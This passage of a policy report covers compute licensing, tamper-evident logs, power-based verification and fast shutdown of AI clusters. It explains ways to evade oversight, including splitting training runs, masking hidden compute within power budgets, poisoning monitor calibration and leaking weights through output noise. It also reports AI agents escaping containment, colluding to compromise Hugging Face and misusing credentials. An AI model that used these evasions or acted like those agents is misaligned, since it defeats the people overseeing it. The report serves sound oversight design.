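2. It traces Larkspur's shareholders until it reaches named people or a government. A 25 percent cutoff would miss five partners with 20 percent each, so it also asks who appoints the directors. A foreign address settles little. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that its chip license requirement follows subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
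3. It checks the money. At $2 per chip per hour, the bill is about $173 million. The payment should come from an account in Larkspur's name, and Larkspur's finances should explain how it can afford that much.
4. It asks what the computing is for. Larkspur answers that it will adapt an existing model to handle customer service calls.
5. It calculates the size of the job. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 90 days of work comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for a covered model under SB 1047. Adapting an existing model for phone calls should take a tiny fraction of that.
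6. It looks for other warning signs. Larkspur is four months old, has no known AI researchers and wants to pay extra to start within a week.
7. It decides. Prairie Compute could ask for a better explanation, offer fewer chips or refuse. In any of these cases it should report the request to the agency, because Larkspur may try another operator next.

The mismatch between purpose and size is the most useful finding here, because a false identity is easier to get than a good reason for needing 40,000 chips. The operator can also check later use against the stated purpose. If Larkspur got 2,000 chips for customer service and then ran them as one continuous training job for three months, the operator should question Larkspur again.

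American banks already follow a similar procedure. A bank that suspects money laundering must generally report it to the Treasury within 30 days and must not tell the customer. A compute license also needs to forbid telling the customer, because a customer who learned of a report could move its work elsewhere.

SB 1047 would have required operators to assess customers before they started, and again only for repeated use. A license should also require regular checks during long rentals, with Bureau of Industry and Security practice as a guide to what to ask for. The bureau's January 2026 terms for chips bound for China require a list of remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An operator could update a similar list every quarter.

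### Splitting the work

Larkspur could avoid all this by splitting the job. Its owners could set up five companies, each of which rents 40,000 chips from a different operator for 18 days. The first company trains the model and saves a copy, the second continues from that copy, and so on. Each rental amounts to about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the covered model threshold, but together they produce the same model as the original 90-day job.

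This relay does not need a fast connection between the sites. A saved copy of the model, including the extra data needed to resume training, might be 10 terabytes, which would take a little over two hours to move at 10 gigabits per second. Capping outgoing data at 100 megabits per second would lengthen each transfer to about nine days, but an operator would normally let a customer transfer its own model out of the facility.

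Each of the five operators could do its check honestly and find nothing wrong. The November 2026 rule seems to have a similar weakness, because it adds up computing across linked data centers but not across unrelated ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers and stay below the threshold at every one.

Only someone who sees every operator's rentals can add up how much computing one customer has rented. A license could require every operator to report each rental above, say, 10^25 operations to the agency, with the customer's owners, payment account, login addresses and dates. The agency could then search for matches between customers with different names, such as a shared bank account or an engineer who logs in for all of them. SB 1047 would have required operators to keep most of this information, but the attorney general would have had to know which operators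 to ask for it.

The customer could respond by splitting the work into still smaller jobs. To keep each job below 10^25 operations, it would need 13 rentals instead of five, each costing about $13 million and each requiring a company with a believable owner and purpose. Shared reporting would make evasion slower and more expensive, though still possible, and one careless link between the companies could expose the whole group. Shared reporting would fail if some of the operators were in countries that did not take part.

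Congress could also make it illegal to split a computing job to stay under the threshold. Banking law has a similar rule. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the customer had split its computing job to evade the threshold, not that its model was dangerous.

### Privacy and competition

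A customer's plans for a training run are a trade secret, and login records can reveal when and where individual engineers work. SB 1047 dealt with part of this privacy problem by letting operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of a named person's. Heim and colleagues found that billing and hardware data are usually enough to recognize a large training run, which is a good answer to the fear that operators would read customers' code.

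Customers may fear that these checks will reveal their plans to rivals. The size and timing of a job are valuable information by themselves, and some operators compete with their customers, as SpaceXAI does with Anthropic at Colossus 1. The license should restrict customer files to a compliance team and keep the operator's own model developers from seeing them. For the same reason, operators should send their reports to the agency and not to one another.

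Customer checks also give operators an excuse to turn away competitors. A license could limit this by listing the grounds for refusal and letting a rejected customer appeal to the agency, which would already have the operator's report.

Another objection is that the checks would burden ordinary businesses and drive customers to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a computing threshold that would cover frontier development but exempt most customers, and that the government would adjust as technology changed. They also argue that checks are more precise than restrictions on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut it off at any time, whereas a seller has little control over a chip after shipping it.

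A high threshold removes most of the burden, because few customers rent $100 million of computing. But the biggest customers, which are the ones that matter, can still go abroad. Egan and Heim propose that the United States persuade other governments to adopt similar checks. BIS has chosen a harsher method for its November rule, threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on the chips they can buy.

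## Record keeping and tamper-evident logs

An agency investigating a split training run or a theft of model weights must rely largely on the operator's own records. A license can specify what the operator must record and require that later changes be detectable, but the agency also needs ways to catch entries that were false from the start.

### What an operator would record

Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and fraud detection. Ansari lists hardware configurations, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth, and rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. The table adds records that billing wouldn't require and gives a second source for checking each one.

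| Record | What an entry contains | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Serial number, rack, dates of arrival and removal | Sellers' delivery reports, physical counts |
| Jobs | Start, end, number of chips, type of work | Power meters |
| Customers | Owners, stated purpose, payments | Bank records, the customer's own files |
| Staff access | Who entered a room or logged in, and who approved it | Cameras, guard rosters |
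| Network changes | New cables, changed settings, approvals | Inspectors' survey of the cabling |
| Shutdown tests | Time to stop, failures, raw readings | Power meters |

At a site like Abilene, several companies would hold the records, which would make them harder to falsify. If Crusoe kept the power readings and Oracle kept the job records, the two companies would have to cooperate to hide a job.

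### How long to keep the records

American exporters must keep their records for five years. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*, the five years run from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. The State Department and the Census Bureau also require five years, according to the Census Bureau's *Record Retention* (2013).

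Anti-money-laundering rules generally require banks to keep records for five years, and to keep a customer's identifying information until five years after the account closes. SB 1047 would have required seven years for records of customer checks.

A compute license could follow the banking rule by requiring operators to keep records for five years after a customer's last job. Storage costs would not justify a shorter period. If 100,000 chips each produced a 100-byte log entry every minute, the log would grow by about 5.3 terabytes a year, and five years of entries would fit on one 28-terabyte hard drive.

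### Hash chains

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte fingerprint whether the input is one line or a whole library. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint as well as the new entry:

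h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

If entry 500 names the administrator who copied a set of model weights, and the operator later changes the name, the entry will no longer match its recorded hash, h(500). An inspector who recalculates the chain of hashes from the beginning will find the mismatch at entry 500.

The operator could get around this by recalculating every fingerprint from 500 onward or by cutting off the end of the chain. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents whose log stores the chain's length and latest fingerprint in a separate file, so that missing entries show up. But anyone who controls the machine can change both the log and the file, and the paper notes that a file on the same machine is no substitute for a trusted copy elsewhere.

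A licensed operator could instead send the latest fingerprint of its log to the agency every hour. The agency could then detect any later change to the entries that fingerprint covers.

### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a chain can mean working through thousands of others, which a Merkle tree avoids. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so a million entries take 20 rounds (2^20 is 1,048,576).

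To prove that an entry is in the tree, the operator gives the inspector the entry and the neighboring fingerprint from each round. The 20 fingerprints, at 32 bytes each, total 640 bytes. The inspector combines them with the entry in order and checks that the result equals the root the agency already holds. Much larger logs need only slightly longer proofs. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design with proofs of about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

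The inspector sees one entry and learns almost nothing about the rest, but the operator should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess a short entry, such as a customer's name and a number of chips, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of a tamper-evident log is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that now covers billions of website certificates. A browser uses a secure site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created a false one for Google. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency.

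Companies that issue website certificates submit them to tamper-evident logs, which are Merkle trees. Each log regularly signs and publishes its current root. Outside monitors download the new entries, so website owners can find out about certificates they never requested.

A dishonest log operator might show different people different histories. The operator could give a victim's browser a tree that contains a false certificate and give monitors a tree that leaves it out. Each tree would look fine on its own, but the operator would have to sign a root for each.

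A monitor that obtained both roots could demand a consistency proof, a short list of fingerprints showing that the later tree contains everything in the earlier one, in the same order. No such proof exists for two conflicting histories, so the log's signatures on both roots would be evidence against it. This works only if people compare the roots they receive.

A compute log would have to be private, but its roots could be public because they reveal nothing useful. If the operator published a signed root every hour, the agency, auditors and customers could all check that they had the same root. A customer could also demand proof that the log lists its job with the right number of chips. Without outside observers, even a well-built log is only local evidence. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) accepts this limit for its own design for recording AI policy decisions.

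### False and missing entries

Hash chains and Merkle trees let the agency verify that nobody has changed an entry since it received the log's fingerprint, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. An operator could label a secret training run "maintenance" or leave it out of the log altogether.

Log entries can also disappear by accident. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and Shoaib, 2025) found that existing systems lose a lot of data under heavy load. The paper's own system performed 10 to 25 times better under high stress and lost almost no data. A license should require numbered entries, so that gaps are obvious, and should limit how much data can be lost.

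The software should block the most sensitive actions, such as copying model weights, until the log has stored a record of them. This would be excessive for routine chip readings, because a brief gap in the log does less harm than interrupting a large training run.

### Checking the log against the power meter

To catch false entries, the agency has to compare the log with something the operator finds hard to fake. Electricity is the obvious choice. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that draw 1.4 kilowatts each and are busy 90 percent of the time for 30 days:

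100,000 × 1.4 kW × 720 hours × 0.9 = about 90,700 megawatt-hours

If the meter records about 90,700 megawatt-hours in a month but the logged jobs account for only 80,000, the missing 10,700 or so would be enough to run 10,600 chips nonstop for that month. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that, the chips could complete 2.8 × 10^25 operations, almost three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

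The explanation may be innocent, such as failed jobs, cooling equipment or idle chips, which still use some power. Meters closer to the chips reduce this uncertainty but cost more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a few standard meters can cover a whole site, while metering every chip might require altering thousands of servers. Meters on the units that distribute power to servers seem a sensible compromise. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

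A mismatch between an operator's log and its electricity meter is much stronger evidence of a problem than a match is of honesty. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100 chip and found that it varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the precision of the arithmetic. An operator can therefore use low-energy operations for its declared work and the energy saved for undeclared work.

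In the researchers' demonstration, a chip doing declared work at about 22 percent of its capacity also did hidden work equal to 41 percent of its capacity, and used no more energy than a run with no hidden work. In the worst case they calculated, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic.

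Kimpson and colleagues reduced the figure to 5.9 percent, but only by adding several checks and assumptions. For example, they assumed that the inspector could rerun the declared work and knew the clock speed of the operator's chips during the original run. No method for establishing that speed is ready for use. They also studied only single chips, so the limit for a whole facility is unknown.

The agency could also check efficiency, using an approach Baker and colleagues describe. A job of 5 × 10^25 operations should take about 14 million chip-hours at the speeds assumed above. If the log shows 20 million, either the job ran inefficiently or other work ran under its name. Honest operators sometimes run inefficient jobs, so a mismatch would justify questions rather than a penalty.

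### Recognizing training from its power use

Power readings can also reveal what kind of work a facility is doing. During training, the chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 caused swings of tens of megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

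In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected this rhythm with a meter that took as few as two readings per second. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they found varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, they still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs, and the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train the model.

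The researchers had no measurements from a real site, and other work with a regular rhythm could set off the alarm. If the results held at a real site, a power meter would be a cheap addition to a license.

A sensor on an individual chip can be more precise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current one Nvidia H200 drew during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

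If the sensors on each chip raised a false alarm about once every nine hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An agency would have to monitor a sample of chips, or investigate only when many raised an alarm together.

The reference recording is another weak point. Kimpson found that inserting 90 seconds of training into about half an hour of calibration data was enough to stop the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training, without causing false alarms that might reveal the problem. Inspectors should therefore control what the chips run during the recording.

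### Checking the work without seeing it

Customers will object to inspectors reading their code, data or conversations. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check a site's work without this access:

1. A device at the edge of the site's network hashes everything that enters or leaves. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator can watch the line to confirm this.
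2. The operator stores the original data.
3. The inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the work and tells the inspector whether the results match.

Random sampling makes checking the records practical. If an operator misreports one record in 1,000, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Storing a year of data for 100,000 chips would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost.

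The design has a serious gap, since an operator could smuggle out information by hiding it in the small random variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The device also cannot detect secret work whose results stay inside the site. Nobody has yet tested the full design on hardware.

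Other researchers have tried to make the checks require less computation. A full cryptographic proof that a large model produced a given answer can take hundreds of seconds. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator instead puts the intermediate steps into a Merkle tree and reveals only a few that the checker picks at random. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar method to training. Protected hardware loads a saved section of the model, confirms that its hash matches the record, and repeats some training steps to check that the results agree within a small tolerance.

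A license shouldn't depend on verification built into chips yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests starting with cryptographic audit trails and self-reporting, because chip-based verification would take years to build. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Ansari argues that the equipment should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, like the equipment international nuclear inspectors use. This standard suits a domestic license especially well, because the law could make a broken seal or a missing fingerprint a violation in itself.

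### Who holds the log and who can read it

The operator should hold the full log, and the agency should hold the roots, along with the inventory and large-job reports it already receives. If the agency held the full logs, one break-in could expose the customers of every licensed site. But an operator under investigation might destroy its log, which can't be restored from the roots, so an independent custodian could keep an encrypted copy that neither the operator nor the agency could open alone.

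Within the constitutional limits on inspection, inspectors could routinely read records of the chip inventory, job sizes, staff access, network changes and shutdown tests. They would rarely need a customer's prompts, training data or code. If a cross-check found a large discrepancy, they could first ask for a private rerun, and examine the customer's material only if the rerun didn't explain the discrepancy.

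Some information is safest if it never leaves the site. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site under the owner's supervision, and suggest letting the owner open a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions.

An operator could limit how much sensitive data it stores for checking by deleting most of it after a few days, letting large customers keep their own, or saving only a sample that the inspector selects by hash. A license could therefore require the operator to keep the log for five years but the contents of customers' work for only days, unless an investigation is open. The log should also record every search an inspector makes, so that the operator can show if someone at the agency looked for trade secrets.

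## Engineering a fast shutdown of a large cluster

When logs or alarms show a job that shouldn't be running, someone has to be able to stop it. In November 2026, OpenAI described a working system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarizes the company's paper *Managing frontier AI risk*.

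### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research workload in which a model produces output. That includes the practice tasks models attempt during training, as well as evaluations and data processing. Other AI models monitor this work and can raise an alarm or halt a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps:

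1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that temporarily stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This protection covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. The company has separate shutdown arrangements for its public services.

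Refusing new output doesn't stop programs that the model has already started. Control Room would probably not halt pretraining either, because in that first, long stage of training, a model learns from existing data and nobody requests output from it. A license would have to cover both running programs and pretraining.

### The pause of September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1, and decided to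 start a new training run rather than resume the one involved.

The model had only asked an outside chatbot for help with a research question. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could have copied more than half of a 2-terabyte model in two and a half hours, but only 0.2 percent of it in 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detected suspicious activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. A model could therefore have kept working for an hour before anyone ordered a pause. OpenAI now pauses work automatically if a model reaches the internet, EconoTimes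 reports. A license should limit the total time between the first alarm and the model's last output.

### Five ways to stop the machines

An operator can stop a cluster at several points, from the software down to the power supply. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, except for OpenAI's 35 seconds.

| Step | Speed | What is lost | What keeps running | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
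| End the jobs | 35 seconds at OpenAI | Work since the last save | Programs the model has already started, other customers' jobs | AI developer, or the company that assigns chips to jobs |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to minutes | Access to data and tools | Work that needs no further access | Whoever issued them |
| Cut outside network links | Seconds, once staff act | Contact with users and other sites | Everything inside the site | Company that runs the network |
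| Power down chips | Minutes | Everything in the chips' memory | Storage, cooling, other racks | Company that runs the computers |
| Cut power to a hall | Seconds to minutes | Everything in memory, and possibly some hardware | Other halls and other sites | Company that runs the building |

At Abilene, these steps would probably involve OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe, so a license would have to specify who acts and who calls whom.

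An order to end a job should also specify how. *Control Channel*, a guide from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes separate commands to cancel, drain or pause a task in Inspect, a tool for testing AI models. Draining lets work already under way finish, which is fine for maintenance but not for a model that is attacking another company. By default, pausing only prevents new work from starting, though the user can add an option to freeze current work too.

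Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give a job access to other systems. Stopping the model may not be enough, because a key works for anyone who has it. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's key to the code-hosting site GitHub, TechSpot reports, and OpenAI's agents used keys found online to obtain Census Bureau data. An operator can't revoke keys that another organization issued, so its emergency plan needs contact details for the organizations its customers' jobs can reach.

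Cutting the cluster's outside network links is the best first step if model weights are leaving the site, or if nobody knows which job is responsible for the problem. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test that should have kept them apart, and 700 of them compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until OpenAI knew which jobs were responsible, it could not have ended them by job number, but it could have disconnected the cluster.

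Powering down the chips clears their memory but leaves the model in storage. NVIDIA's *Restore LLM Inference Capacity in Seconds with Shadow Engine Recovery* (2026) explains that a model server normally reloads its weights from storage after a failure, and presents a method that restores service within seconds. Automatic recovery is useful after a crash, but it could also restart a model that someone stopped on purpose. Recovery software should therefore check for a halt order before it restarts anything.

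Cutting the power is harder than it sounds, because data centers have equipment designed to keep them running when the power fails. If the grid supply is interrupted, batteries take over instantly and keep the computers on until generators start. An electric utility therefore can't stop a site just by disconnecting it. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a central battery system typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts and one mounted in a rack supplies 3 to 4 kilowatts. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the grid.) For a site with 300 megawatts of computers, that means:

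- Central systems: 300 ÷ 5 = 60, up to 300 ÷ 2 = 150
- Rack systems: 300,000 ÷ 4 = 75,000, up to 300,000 ÷ 3 = 100,000

Staff could switch off 60 central systems by hand, but not 75,000 rack batteries. A site with rack batteries therefore needs a way to turn them all off together, which designers should include before construction. Cutting power has the advantage that outsiders can confirm it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking a site's power draw, its backup generation and perhaps thermal images.

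### Saved training states and cooling

After a sudden stop, a developer can resume training from the last saved checkpoint but loses the work done since then, on average half the interval between saves. For each hour between saves, a job using 100,000 chips would lose an average of 50,000 chip-hours, or $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is small compared with the cost of the site, so lost work is a weak reason to delay an urgent stop.

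If the order is less urgent, the operator can let the job save a checkpoint first, unless the model or an intruder might control the saving process. A halt order should also lock existing checkpoints so that the developer can't copy one to another site and continue the training run there. The operator shouldn't delete them, because investigators may need them.

Cooling has to keep working after the chips stop, to carry away the heat that remains in the equipment. The worst mistake would be to turn off the pumps while batteries keep the chips running. Suppose a rack that draws 140 kilowatts, like those at Fairwater, shares its heat with 100 kilograms of water that has stopped flowing to the chillers. Heating a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,186 joules:

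140,000 ÷ (100 × 4,186) = about 0.33°C per second

The water would warm by 30°C in 90 seconds. The chips might slow down or shut off before then, but an operator shouldn't rely on that. The operator should stop the chips first and keep the pumps running on backup power until temperatures are safe. How long this takes depends on the design, so the operator could measure it before the facility opens and include the result in its shutdown plan. PJM (2026), the grid operator for Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic region, also lists the behavior of cooling equipment during grid disturbances as needing better coordination.

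### When data centers suddenly leave the grid

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. If a very large user disconnects, generators briefly produce too much power, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise.

On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid, according to NERC. A protective device had failed on a transmission line, and automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six short voltage drops in 82 seconds. Many data centers had controls that counted such drops and switched to backup power after three within a minute. Most of the load stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 7 percent above normal. Neither change endangered the grid, but operators had to act to bring the voltage down.

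A larger loss followed on July 22, 2026. After a line failed, about 3,000 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power. That raised the voltage and caused about 1,100 more megawatts of load to disconnect, PJM reported. Total demand fell by almost 4 percent. Grid operators restored the balance within nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. A sudden shutdown at one site could likewise make its neighbors disconnect.

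The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC on July 16, 2026, to submit its first mandatory standards for data centers and similar users by December 31. Those standards won't yet require sites to stay connected through short disturbances, a requirement PJM expects in 2027. Texas has had its own requirement since August 1, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an opinion piece in Power Magazine by Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon. NERC's draft criteria would cover sites with a connected load of at least 20 megawatts, a high-voltage connection and at least 1 megawatt of computing. In a May alert, NERC asked grid planners to collect data on how fast each site's demand can rise and fall.

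These rules mainly address accidental disconnections. A compute license would have to ensure that a deliberate halt doesn't cause the same problem.

### A 300-megawatt site

Suppose one training job is using all 300 megawatts of a site in Northern Virginia when the operator receives a halt order. If the operator cuts the power at once, the grid loses a fifth as much demand as it did in 2024. If the change in frequency is proportional to the lost demand, the frequency rises by about 0.01 hertz, which is harmless, but the voltage nearby could still jump. Ending the job in software may not be much gentler on the grid, because idle chips use far less power than busy ones.

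The operator can avoid most of this by separating the job from the power it uses:

- **At the start:** the operator withdraws the job's permission to run, cuts its outside links and calls the grid operator.
- **Within 35 seconds:** the job stops. Its chips switch to meaningless calculations that keep power use steady.
- **From one to six minutes:** the operator ends these calculations in six steps of 50 megawatts, one per minute.
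- **Afterwards:** staff power down the chips and leave the pumps on.

The ramp uses 17.5 megawatt-hours, as much as the site normally consumes in three and a half minutes. The 50-megawatt steps are only an example. NERC recommends that grid operators agree on ramp rates with large users but doesn't recommend a specific rate.

A staged ramp works only if the operator still controls the chips' software. If an intruder has taken over, or the network links won't close, the operator should cut the power immediately. The grid has survived losses five and twelve times as large, so concern for the grid isn't a good reason to leave a dangerous job running at one site of this size.

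Cutting power to five sites like this one at once would equal the 2024 loss, and Colossus 2's computers alone draw 1,246 megawatts. Any order covering several large sites should therefore involve the grid operator and, if the danger allows, stagger the power cuts. The software stops can still happen at the same time.

Restarting needs a plan too. OpenAI reported an incident in which a protective system paused changes to how the company assigned computing to its models, while other software kept adding changes to the queue. When the pause ended, the changes all took effect at once and knocked out several model servers, disrupting service for about 30 minutes. At a large site, restarting all the chips at once could also strain the grid.

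### Copies elsewhere and other tenants

Stopping one site may not stop a model that also runs at others. OpenAI has hundreds of computing clusters around the world. Commercial AI services often move traffic automatically when one location fails, and A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* notes that this could keep a service running after a shutdown. Queued tasks may also continue. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says responders must prevent an AI system that has escaped control from operating freely both locally and globally, though they don't have to erase every copy at first.

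A license could require the developer to keep an up-to-date list of every site that holds a given model's weights and whom to contact at each site to halt the model. Whoever has the legal power to order a stop could then notify all the operators at the same time. The list wouldn't help with stolen copies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that controlling models may be impossible once they have spread.

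A shutdown can also stop systems that should keep running. Cutting power to a building that also holds a hospital's patient records could endanger patients. A-Team Insight gives financial examples, such as trading and settlement systems that share infrastructure with an AI service. The operator should therefore be able to isolate a single customer, job or hall, which requires separate networks and power circuits and an accurate record of what runs where.

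In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Perez. Cloud companies have some finer controls. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four steps: limiting a customer's usage, suspending the customer, retiring a model and closing the whole platform. It finds that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer these only in part.

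For the largest sites, the simplest solution is to keep computer systems for hospitals and other essential services out of halls with frontier AI chips. Planning a new site this way adds little to its cost, but an older site with mixed tenants would need time to move some of them.

### Off-switches inside chips

Chips could also contain their own off-switches. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit would need regular cryptographic approval and would block part of the chip's work when that approval ran out. This could disable stolen chips that inspectors can't find, because a thief would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip.

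Chips that need regular approval to keep running would make a poor emergency stop. Petrie suggests approvals that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't disable honest users' chips. A chip could therefore keep running for days after the authority stopped renewing its approval. Designing new chips takes years, and replacing old ones with them takes longer, so a license should rely on the site's own controls for now.

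### What a license could test

An agency could test most of this with a harmless practice job. The job would produce text, hold a test credential, send data outside and start a second program. An examiner would then order a halt without warning and record several times:

- when the job produced its last output
- when the last data left the site
- when other systems began rejecting the credential
- when the second program stopped
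- whether recovery software restarted the job, at this site or another

The license could set a time limit for each, such as one minute for output and five for credentials. Power meters would provide a separate check on whether the chips had stopped.

Some drills should disable the automatic system, since that is what failed in September. Staff would have to stop the job by hand within, say, 10 minutes, using controls that don't depend on the main network. The license should also name someone on every shift who can act without asking permission, because a clearly marked button doesn't help if nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show how even the simplest stop can fail.

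Testing everything at full power would be expensive and could disturb the grid, so the operator could test one hall at a time and do a complete shutdown only before the site opens and during major maintenance. The software tests are cheap enough to run every month.

A fast shutdown mechanism also gives attackers a target. An attacker who could forge a halt order might shut down a competitor's training run, and one who disabled a system like Control Room would stop all the work it covers. Mistakes can also spread widely, as in December 2024, when one internal change disrupted all of OpenAI's services for more than four hours.

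Halt orders should carry a digital signature, a unique number to prevent reuse, and the exact jobs or halls they cover. Petrie recommends that several independent parties cooperate to use the keys to a chip's off-switch, and the same rule could apply to an order to cut power. One authorized person should be enough to order a pause that staff can easily reverse, because waiting for a second signature could take longer than the stop itself. Examiners could send the operator forged, expired and repeated orders to see whether it rejects them.

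The shutdown controls also need protection from the models they are supposed to stop. The controls should run on separate machines, with accounts and network connections that no research job can reach. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI already has teams of its models try to break out of its isolated environments. A license could require a similar test of the shutdown system, in which models try to block a halt order or restart a job afterward.

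## Legal power to order a halt: the AI Kill Switch Act and Britain's data center bill

A company that can stop a cluster in seconds may still refuse, or wait while its lawyers argue. In 2026 an American bill and an amendment to a British one proposed giving officials the power to order a halt. That June, the US government used export controls to force two AI models offline without such a law.

### Which companies the American bill covers

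Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices (U.S. Congress, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about three weeks on 100,000 chips.

The duties apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the total. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

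The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue has little to do with danger. A startup with an extremely capable model and no customers yet would have no duties under the act. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could partly correct this, because the act requires it to revise both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

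### What counts as an incident

Homeland Security could order a halt only after a "covered incident," which means any of the following:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
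- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its own weights

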